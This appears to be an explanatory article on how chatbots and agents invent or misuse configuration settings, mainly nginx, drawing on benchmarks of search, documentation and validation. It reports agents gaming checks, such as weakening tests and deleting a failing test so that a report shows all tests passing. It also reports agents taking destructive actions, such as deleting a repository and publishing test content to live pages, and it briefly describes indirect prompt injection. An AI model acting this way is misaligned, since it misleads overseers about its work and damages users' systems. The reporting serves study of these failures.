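The researchers tested two models both with and without search:

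| Model | Legal cases | Research | Medical guidelines | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| the same, with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| the same, with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

Newer models have replaced both of these, and the researchers designed the questions to be hard, so the rates are much higher than a user would see on ordinary questions. The coding column gives the share of whole answers that contained an invention, while the other columns give the share of individual claims that were invented. This means a long coding answer with one bad function call counts as a complete failure.

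In coding, search reduced GPT-5.2-thinking's hallucinated answers from about 193 out of 600 (32%) to 95 (16%). Reasoning helped much less. Without search, the non-reasoning version of GPT-5.2 had a hallucination rate of 36.8% in coding, less than five points higher than the thinking version. DeepSeek's reasoning model hallucinated more often in coding than its non-reasoning model, at 74.6% compared with 67.8%.

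With web search, Claude Opus 4.5's hallucinated answers to coding questions rose from about 154 to 174. Thirteen of the additional 20 were about Elixir. The count rose slightly for Python and Scala and stayed the same for R. A difference this small could be chance, especially since the three answers in a conversation are related. The result is stronger evidence that search didn't help Opus with code than that it made Opus worse.

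The reason is unclear. Each model used its own company's search tool with the default settings, so Opus may have searched less often for coding questions or found less useful pages. The checker may also have made mistakes. It had to find a function on the web to confirm that the function existed, which is harder for an obscure Elixir library than for a popular Python one.

Across all the models, invented function calls were more common than invented imports or installation steps. The researchers suggest that a function's name appears in many places online, while the details of its behaviour may appear only in the full documentation. Settings probably have the same problem. A quick search will show that nginx has timeouts, but far fewer pages explain that `proxy_read_timeout` applies only to the gap between two reads.

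### A real link can support a false claim

Web search greatly reduced the number of sources that HalluHard's judge could not match to anything real, but it did less to ensure that the sources supported the claims. HalluHard recorded a reference failure when a source was invented or wrongly cited, and a content-grounding failure when the cited source did not support the claim. An invented source usually led to both failures.

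They published separate rates for the research questions. Subtracting the reference failures from the total hallucination rate gives the share of claims that had a real source but no support from it, shown in the last column:

| Model | Source not found or wrongly cited | Claim unsupported | Real source, claim unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 47.2% |
| the same, with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 46.2% |
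| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 45.4% |
| the same, with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 22.6% |

Nearly all of GPT-5.2-thinking's improvement with web search came from citing fewer invented or garbled references. Almost half of its claims still cited a real source that didn't support them, about the same share as without search. Opus made both kinds of error less often with search.

Part of the explanation may be the kind of source each model chose. GPT cited more research papers, which are often available only as PDFs. The models couldn't open PDFs from the search results, so they could find a paper's title and summary but couldn't check its details. Claude cited more encyclopedic pages, which it could read.

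The researchers compared the judge with two people who labelled more than 120 claims from ten answers. The judge agreed with their consensus 97% of the time on whether a source existed and 88% of the time on whether it supported the claim. The two people agreed with each other on support about 93% of the time. The judge's errors are too small to explain Opus's large improvement, but a difference of a few points between two models may mean little.

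Software manuals are usually web pages, so PDFs should be less of an obstacle for settings, but a manual's length can cause a similar problem. A chatbot might claim that `proxy_read_timeout 30s;` limits the time for the whole response and link to nginx's page on its proxy module. The link works, and the page documents that directive among dozens of others. A user who searches the page for the directive's name will find it and may feel reassured, even though the entry says the timeout does not apply to the whole response.

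To check the claim, the user has to read the sentence the chatbot relied on. Asking the chatbot to quote that sentence makes this quicker, but the user still has to look for the quotation on the page, because a model can also invent quotations.

### Why coding answers improved in later turns

In the legal, research and medical conversations, hallucination rates rose from one turn to the next. The researchers think this happened because models build on their own earlier mistakes. To test this, they counted how many incorrect references from the first answers to research questions reappeared later. GPT-5.2 repeated 34 out of 166, or about 20%, GPT-5.2-thinking repeated 19 out of 152, and Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 out of 256. Word-for-word repetition explains some of the later errors, but a false reference can also influence an answer that doesn't mention it again.

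In coding conversations, by contrast, later turns had fewer hallucinated answers. These conversations tended to start with a broad request to build something and then narrow to a single function or a slow database query, which left the model less room to make things up. The scoring may have exaggerated the improvement. If answers to narrow questions contain fewer function calls, fewer of those answers will contain a wrong call, even if each call is just as likely to be wrong.

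Many conversations about settings also narrow, from "Set up nginx for my site" to "What unit does this timeout use?" But HalluHard's simulated user couldn't run code or report what happened, so the fall in coding errors doesn't show that chatbots recover well after their advice fails on a real server.

### Unknown names and half-known ones

The researchers also ran a smaller experiment with 350 short questions to find out when models abstain. Some were about details of things that don't exist, such as the height of Mount Everbriar or the gallery that represents an artwork called "Fragments of the Lost Meridian". Others were about real but obscure things, including works by lesser-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. For art and research, the researchers used the same question templates for real and fabricated items, so the two groups differed only in whether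 the item existed.

The models were more likely to decline questions about fabricated items than about obscure real ones, which they more often guessed at and got wrong. The researchers suggest that a fabricated item leaves no consistent trace in the training text, so the model can recognise it as unknown. An obscure item may have left a few traces for the model to guess from.

This seems to contradict the benchmark of impossible programming requests, where models invented details for 94% of the nonexistent npm packages, but the tasks were quite different. "I can't find that artwork" is a complete answer to a short question, while a request for a program leads the model towards writing code. Within the programming benchmark, models also hallucinated less when the same kind of request was worded as a casual question than when it was worded as routine work.

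The models also differed. All 17 in the programming benchmark were open-weight, and many were small, while HalluHard also tested its short questions on commercial models such as GPT-5.2. The names may have contributed too. `serde_ultra` adds a common word to the name of a very popular package, while "Fragments of the Lost Meridian" isn't a variation on any famous title. No experiment has changed these factors one at a time, so it's unclear which matters most.

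The results imply that a model that searches only when a name seems unfamiliar will look up a completely strange name but may skip the search for an option it has only partly learned. For example, nginx's `large_client_header_buffers` takes two values, a number of buffers and a size. A model that has learned only the name could confidently write `large_client_header_buffers 16k;`, which nginx rejects because the number of buffers is missing. The model could also fail to check an invented name, such as `proxy_total_timeout`, because its parts are familiar.

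More reasoning might help some models notice these gaps. GPT-5.2-thinking abstained significantly more often than GPT-5.2, especially on obscure items, but DeepSeek's models showed the opposite pattern. Developers could instead have a chatbot search for certain types of question, such as those that need an exact name, a permitted value or the syntax for a particular version. This would slow some answers and occasionally spoil an answer about a popular setting with an irrelevant page, but it is probably worth it for obscure settings. Users can also ask for a search, giving their version and naming the official documentation.

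### How much search helps on other tests

The benefit of search depends heavily on how much the model already knows. OpenAI reports that GPT-5-thinking, a 2025 model, had an average hallucination rate of 3.7% with browsing disabled and 1.0% with it enabled on FActScore, a test that uses biographies. Search removed nearly three quarters of the errors, but the model made few without it. On HalluHard, the same model hallucinated at an average rate of 64.8% without search. A question about an obscure setting is likely to be harder than one about a typical biography and easier than many of HalluHard's, so neither test's rate can be assumed to apply to it.

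Google's FACTS benchmark includes separate tests of how well models answer questions from memory and with a search tool. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.6% from memory and 73.2% with search, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*. The two tests use different questions, so the gap of about 43 points doesn't measure how much search helped. Hacks/Hackers also notes that Google's own model ranked first, although the benchmark's private set of questions makes it harder for a company to train for the test.

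OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was much less likely to repeat the error a user had reported. The improvement was largest when the models had very little time to reason, which is encouraging for people who want a quick answer about a setting.

But a set built from older models' mistakes may favour a new model. If some of the flagged answers came from GPT-5.6 Sol, the set includes questions that model was already known to get wrong. The comparison also covers factual errors in general, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better use of search.

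### Outdated pages and pages written by AI

No study seems to have counted how often a chatbot gives the wrong setting because it found a page about another version. HalluHard's totals don't separate such errors from the rest. But there is some reason to expect them, because general web pages far outnumbered official documentation among the top search results in Simon and colleagues' tests, and forum posts and tutorials often stay online unchanged after a new release.

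Companies have made more progress against pages designed to manipulate a model. In an indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or other outside text, hoping a model will follow them. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of such attacks in its automated tests, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. In a separate benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

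This protection does little about outdated advice, such as a well-meant forum post from 2019. The post contains no hidden instructions to block, and the model has to recognize that the advice no longer applies.

Pages written by AI could also make an invented option look real. Suppose a model makes up an option and someone publishes the answer in a tutorial without testing it. Another chatbot might later invent the same name, search for it and find the tutorial. The match would look like independent confirmation, although both names could come from the same naming pattern. This is plausible because models often repeat their inventions, but how often it happens with settings is unknown.

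A calculation shows why the choice of source matters. Suppose a model proposes a name that has a 50% chance of being real, and that 95% of real names appear somewhere on the open web, along with 20% of invented ones because of typing errors, old questions and AI-written pages. Finding the name somewhere online then raises the probability that it is real only to about 83%.

An official index is much more informative. If it lists 99% of real names and almost no invented ones, a name found there is almost certainly real, and not finding a name lowers the probability that it's real to about 1%. NGINX publishes an index like this for its directives, so a chatbot could check `proxy_total_timeout` by opening a single page. To check that a real directive works as described and exists in the user's version, the chatbot still has to open the directive's own entry.

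## What do agents that inspect and test the system add?

An official index can show that a directive exists, but not whether the user's own copy of nginx supports it or whether it has the effect the user wants. An agent can check both by running commands on the server. These checks expose most invented names within seconds, but they are less effective at catching real settings that do the wrong thing. Running commands also lets the agent break a working server.

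### One request, step by step

Suppose the user who wants nginx to cut off any request after 30 seconds in total gives the job to an agent with a terminal on the server. In each turn, the model writes a command, the harness runs it, and the output becomes part of the model's input for the next turn. A careful agent could work like this:

| What the agent does | What this can catch |
|---|---|
| runs `nginx -V` to see the version and how this copy was built | advice for another version, or for a module this copy lacks |
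| searches a saved manual for that version | invented names, and real names that mean something else |
| edits a copy of the configuration file | damage to the working file |
| runs `nginx -t` on the copy | unknown names, malformed values and misplaced lines |
| reads the error and revises the line | its own first wrong guess |
| starts a test server, sends a slow request and times it | a valid setting that doesn't do what the user asked |

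The manual lists no total limit, so an agent that reads it could settle the matter early. Suppose the agent instead tries `proxy_total_timeout 30s;` and then `proxy_timeout 30s;`. `nginx -t` rejects both but accepts the third attempt, `proxy_read_timeout 30s;`, which is valid but doesn't set a total limit. An agent that stops at the first successful test will often end up with the nearest real directive, whether or not it does what the user asked.

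Timing a request can reveal the mistake if the agent picks the right request. For example, the agent could run a small backend that sends one line every 5 seconds for a minute. A working 30-second limit would end the response halfway, but with `proxy_read_timeout 30s;` the response runs for the full minute. A silent backend would seem to confirm the wrong answer, as in Daly's experiment with a slow listener. After the test, the agent should tell the user that nginx has no option to limit the total response time.

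*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) includes part of a log from a similar job, in which an agent had to set up an nginx server with custom logging. The agent put the line that uses a log format above the line that defines it. `nginx -t` reported an unknown log format, the agent swapped the two lines, and the next test succeeded. This loop of testing and fixing works very well for this kind of mistake, because the model could already write both directives and the error message identified the one thing that was out of place.

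In that system, the model proposes eight commands at each turn and a second model picks one. Only three of the eight proposals at this point included `nginx -t`. The agent finished in 11 turns. Without the second model, it also succeeded in all four runs but took 14 to 17 turns.

### Agents that don't check

An agent may not run a test even when one is available. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied seven coding models on tasks that included Terminal-Bench, a collection of jobs for agents working at a command line. After a turn in which a model edited a file, it ran a recognisable check before its next edit only 6% to 14% of the time. These figures exaggerate how much the models neglected testing, since a model can sensibly edit several files and test them together, but the researchers also found that prompting for more checks helped.

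A reminder after each edit raised the average success rate on Terminal-Bench from 55% to between 58% and 60%, depending on how the harness delivered it. On an nginx logging task, when reminded, Qwen3.7-Max checked the configuration, the server's responses and the access log, and it passed. Without the reminder, it stopped before finishing its plan.

A separate reviewer helped more than asking the agent to recheck its own work before finishing. The reviewer was another model with access to the running system, which tested the work and sent its findings back for repair. It raised success by 6 to 9.5 points and cost 13% to 25% more. Rechecking raised success by 0.7 to 6 points, and the versions that rejected the agent's first attempt to finish cost 60% to 76% more. One likely reason for the difference in success is that a model tends to overlook the same cases when it tests as when it writes.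 In one task, MiniMax-M2.5 tested a search pattern and marked it as finished, but the reviewer tried a line with the date before the IP address and the pattern missed it.

Models also differ in how often they run the programs they write. In the programming trials of *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran its finished program in every trial, GPT-5 in 53% of trials, and Gemini Flash in none.

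A long log of commands doesn't show that an agent's answer is right. *Toward Agentic SysAdmin* (2026) tested agents on system administration and found that six of the eight models that used their tools made more tool calls in the runs they got wrong, from 1.2 to over 2 times as many. Hard questions probably cause both the extra searching and the wrong answers. Another model, Granite 4, averaged six tool calls per run but hardly ever opened a configuration file, and it was wrong 73% of the time. It is more useful to check whether the log shows the agent opening the relevant file and testing the result.

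### Documentation that is always in view

Agents can neglect documentation in the same way. The clearest example comes from Next.js, a framework for building websites, and its maker, Vercel. In January 2026, Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* reported tests on features of Next.js 16 that were too new to be in the models' training data. In one arrangement, the documentation came as a "skill", an optional package that the agent could open when it saw a need. In another, an index of the documentation sat in AGENTS.md, a file that the harness adds to the model's input on every turn:

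| Documentation | Passed everything | Project built | Passed behaviour tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 53% | 84% | 63% |
| optional package | 53% | 84% | 58% |
| optional package, with instructions to use it | 79% | 95% | 84% |
| index always in context | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In 56% of cases, the agents never opened the optional package, so having it made no difference to the overall result. The index contained only 8 kilobytes of file names showing where to find each topic, and an instruction to prefer the documentation to what the model remembered. Vercel suggests the index worked because the agent no longer had to decide whether to look anything up.

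The wording of the instructions also affected the agent's results. One task used a new caching feature that also needs a change in `next.config.ts`, the project's configuration file. The agent wrote the page correctly but missed the configuration change when instructed to open the documentation first, and got both right when instructed to explore the project first. This is one of the few published cases in which an agent's error was a missing setting.

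These tests are small. Vercel doesn't give the number of tasks, but all its percentages fit 19 tasks, which would make each worth about 5 points. The optional package's slightly lower score on the behaviour tests would then be a difference of one task. Vercel, which sells hosting for Next.js, also wrote the tests itself. It chose features that the models were unlikely to know, so the gain should be smaller on older features.

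A later public table, Next.js' *AI Agent Evaluations*, covers 21 tasks and was last updated on March 17, 2026:

| Model and agent | Without the documentation | With it, through AGENTS.md |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex, Codex | 86% | 100% |
| GPT 5.4, Codex | 86% | 95% |
| Composer 2.0, Cursor | 76% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 76% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 71% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 67% | 100% |
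| Gemini 3.0 Pro, Gemini CLI | 67% | 90% |
| Composer 1.5, Cursor | 62% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code | 57% | 86% |
| GPT 5.2 Codex, Codex | 52% | 86% |
| MiniMax M2.7, OpenCode | 52% | 62% |
| Kimi K2.5, OpenCode | 19% | 52% |

The average rises from 64% to 88%. According to a footnote, the last column shows the additional tasks that passed once agents had the documentation. If the column only adds passes, the table can't show whether the documentation made agents fail tasks they had passed without it. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, and four of the twelve pairs had already reached 100%, so the same tasks would now be a poor test of the leading agents.

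*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, 2026), however, found that such files didn't generally raise success rates on ordinary repository tasks and added over 20% to the cost. Agents followed specific instructions in the files well, but general overviews of a repository didn't help. This is compatible with Vercel's result, because an overview mostly repeats what an agent can learn by opening the project's files, whereas Vercel's index pointed agents to facts that the models had never learned.

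Next.js now installs its documentation with the framework, so the agent's copy matches the project's version. From version 16.3, the development server also adds a note to AGENTS.md that directs agents to that copy, under the heading "This is NOT the Next.js you know" (Next.js published its current guide in October 2026). Doing the same for nginx would solve the HTTP/2 problem, because each server's manual would give the right configuration line for its version.

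### Putting a validator in the loop

An agent that has no manual, or ignores it, can still learn from error messages. In Jouini's Terraform tests, GPT-4o's pass rate rose from 70% with documentation tools to 84% with repairs, which allowed up to three retries. GPT-4o passed 83% of the tasks within two attempts and failed all four attempts on 16%. So when an agent has failed twice with the same kind of error, another retry is unlikely to help.

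This is partly because a validator rejects a wrong name without supplying the right one, as nginx does with its "unknown directive" message. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, a much smaller model, also improved with repairs, from 46% to 63%, but invented arguments still caused 27 of its 69 remaining failures, compared with 2 of 29 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o could usually recall or look up the correct argument after a rejection, while Qwen tended to replace one wrong name with another.

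Developers can write more helpful error messages. Some errors in Next.js 16.3 list two or three labelled fixes, each with a link to a page that explains its drawbacks. Similarly, nginx's error for the nonexistent setting `proxy_total_timeout` could list the real timeout settings with one line about each, which would help people as much as agents.

*Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code* (Khan, Wasif and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate system for Terraform, which divides the work among eight agents. One plans the resources, another fits the plan to the provider's current schema, and a third writes the file under constraints that block any argument outside that schema. Others check the file's syntax, compliance with security rules and cost, and one tests it in a sandbox, an isolated imitation of the cloud. When a check fails, the system turns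 the error into a small, specific edit so that the model doesn't rewrite parts that already work.

GPT-5 reportedly solved 12.5% of the tasks when given only a few examples, 35.8% when it could retry with plain-language versions of the errors, and 54.9% with hints from similar solved tasks. The full system solved 74.0%. Removing the sandbox cut that to 56.9%, the largest drop from removing any one agent, because some faults appear only when Terraform tries to carry out the plan.

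The design is more useful than the exact results, which should be treated with caution. The caption of the main results table labels the full system's column "placeholder values", although the abstract and later tables repeat the same figures. GPT-5's starting score is also suspiciously low, at less than half of what the older GPT-4o scored without help on the same benchmark in the Terraform retrieval study.

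In Ghorab, Abdel Latif and Saied (2026), in *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild*, the validator repairs files itself. The researchers collected 10,000 Kubernetes files with 13,495 security and reliability faults and asked six models to fix them. A repair counted if the file matched the official schema and three scanning tools no longer found a fault. GPT-5.4 did best:

| What GPT-5.4 received | Faults repaired | New faults introduced |
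|---|---|---|
| the file alone | 44.4% | 391 |
| the file and the type of fault | 89.9% | 519 |
| the same, with a description of the fault | 90.6% | 392 |
| the same, with schema repair before and after | 98.6% | 79 |

Most of the improvement came from telling the model what was wrong, which a scanner can do automatically. The schema tool then filled in missing fields, converted values to the right type and deleted sections that the schema doesn't allow. Deletion is risky because if a model invents an option to meet a user's request, removing it makes the file valid but leaves the request unmet, and this scoring would still count the repair as a success. Ghorab and colleagues acknowledge that they never ran the repaired files, so the 98.6% is the pass rate on static checks.

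In *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML*, Davineni (2026) goes further and stops the model from editing the file at all. The model names a resource, a field and a new value, such as five copies of a certain program, and about 150 lines of ordinary code replace the old value in the file. The rest of the file, including the comments, stays unchanged.

Davineni gave each method 83 known changes, five times each. The ordinary code made all 415 edits correctly. Claude Sonnet 5, rewriting the whole file, got 97.6% right, but on 6 of the 83 tasks it succeeded in some runs and damaged the file in others. When it wrote patches (short lists of lines to change), a common patching tool applied 96% of them, but 14% of all the patches silently changed the wrong place or damaged a neighbouring setting. Letting the tool ignore differences in spacing raised that share to 20%.

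About 80 of the 83 tasks came from a single file, so the rates may not hold elsewhere. The method also only changes values that are already in the file and rejects any field it can't find. That would block `proxy_total_timeout`, but also a correct directive that the user hasn't added yet. The method can't check whether the requested change is a good idea, so a person has to approve each edit before it takes effect.

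### What a passing test can miss

Validators only compare a file with rules, so they miss the most stubborn mistakes, which break no rule. In the simplest case, the program accepts an invented setting without an error, so the agent has no error to learn from. The agent can test for this with an extreme value. If it sets an invented `total_timeout` to 1 second and a request that takes ten seconds still succeeds, the program is probably ignoring the line. No study seems to have measured how often agents try this.

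*NetConfArena* (2026) points out a similar problem in networks, where a device can accept a command without the network then behaving as intended. In *FDE-Bench*, Ding, Zhan and colleagues (2026) measured how much faulty work gets past the early checks. They gave seven models 136 tasks that involved writing or repairing Docker or Kubernetes configuration for small applications. Every model had the same four tools, including a terminal in which it could build and run the application. The researchers then rebuilt each system from the submitted files and checked it in stages.

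The best model, Gemini-3.6-Flash, solved 75% of the tasks, and the worst, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, solved 53%. These are the first stages at which the 313 failed attempts went wrong:

| Stage | What had to happen | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| build | the files produce something that can run | 52 |
| readiness | the services start and stay up | 110 |
| behaviour | requests get the right responses, and alarms go off only when they should | 97 |
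| specification | the system has the required copies, size and security limits | 54 |

Five out of six failures had passed the build. Any tests the agents ran themselves had also missed these faults, though about a third of the failed attempts hit a limit on time or steps, and some of those might have succeeded with a higher limit. When the researchers deliberately submitted a health check that tested nothing, it passed the readiness stage, and only later checks caught it.

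Rebuilding from the files also exposes fixes that won't last. An agent can start a service manually, see the page load, and end its work without writing the change to the configuration. The problem then returns at the next restart.

Models solved 82% of the tasks that began with a broken configuration, compared with 51% of those that began with no configuration, which is encouraging for troubleshooting. The two groups contained different tasks, but the gap was at least 20 percentage points for every model. A broken configuration still contains many correct names and values, and its errors show where to start.

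Agents are also less dependable than their average scores suggest. On the 12 infrastructure tasks in *InfraBench* (2026), the best of 18 combinations of model and agent, Claude Fable 5 with Claude Code, averaged 89% with partial credit but completed only 78% of its attempts perfectly. On two of the tasks, none of its three attempts was perfect.

Neither benchmark tested its models without tools, so the results can't show how much the tools added. The best comparison with and without tools is still Jouini's, but it used GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

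An agent can miss faults in parts of the system it doesn't test. Take the report page that needs 45 seconds, behind a load balancer that closes idle connections after 30. An agent working on the nginx server can request the page directly from nginx, receive it after 45 seconds and conclude that the page works. The page still fails for visitors, because their requests go through the load balancer. To detect the fault, the agent has to send its request along the same path as a visitor's.

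An agent can also pass a test by changing the test. Lee (2026), in *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair*, analysed 300 reports from a system that wrote and repaired tests for a large business application over 126 days. The reports covered ten families of related tests. Seven eventually passed, after an average of 3.4 rounds of repair, and three never did. One of those three produced 113 consecutive reports without a test that could run. People see similar repetition in conversations with chatbots, but here it went on for much longer because nobody was there to stop it.

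Two of the seven successes were not real, because the agent had weakened the tests. In one, it replaced a check that a value was exactly 5 with a check that it was anything other than empty or zero. In the other, it deleted the test that kept failing, and the final report then showed that every remaining test had passed. Without those two, half of the families converged. These results come from one system and one person's labelling, but the same problem can arise wherever the agent's goal is a passing test. For example, an agent told to make `nginx -t` succeed can delete the line the user asked for.

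Lee recommends stopping after six or seven repairs and requiring a person to approve any change to what a test checks. For a setting, the user can write the check before the agent starts and keep it where the agent can't edit it. For example, the check could require that a response that sends a line every 5 seconds ends after 30 seconds.

### The cost of a wrong command

When a chatbot suggests a bad command, the user can catch it before running it, but an agent may have already run it. Small risks also add up over a long job. If each command had a 0.5% chance of doing harm, a job of 30 commands would have about a 14% chance of doing harm at least once.

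Testing can itself damage the system. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, Qwen3.7-Max had to set up a code repository that publishes web pages automatically. When told to verify its work, it deleted the repository to prepare for another test, which also removed the publishing script. It tried to rebuild everything but failed the task, which it had passed without the instruction. On the same task, Kimi-K2.7-Code, when asked to recheck, published test content to the live pages and left it there.

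With nginx, the effect of an invalid configuration depends on which command the agent uses to apply it. A reload checks the new configuration first and keeps the old one running if the check fails. A restart stops the server, which then can't start again with an invalid file. Neither command catches a setting that is valid but wrong. If the agent reloads nginx with `proxy_read_timeout 30s;` in place, the total limit still doesn't work, and the report that takes 45 seconds to prepare and sends nothing during that time now fails for everyone, even without the load balancer.

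Human supervision may catch some of this. Ding and colleagues had a junior engineer direct Claude Sonnet 5 through 25 of their tasks. They solved 23, compared with 18 for the model alone. With only one engineer, the difference could easily be chance, and the engineer also had better tools than the model had alone.

For a single server, it is sensible to let the agent read files, edit a copy and run tests on a spare port, but to have it show the user the changed lines before anyone reloads nginx. The user should save the old file first so that a bad setting is easy to reverse. That backup won't restore a deleted repository or database, so commands that delete things need their own approval.
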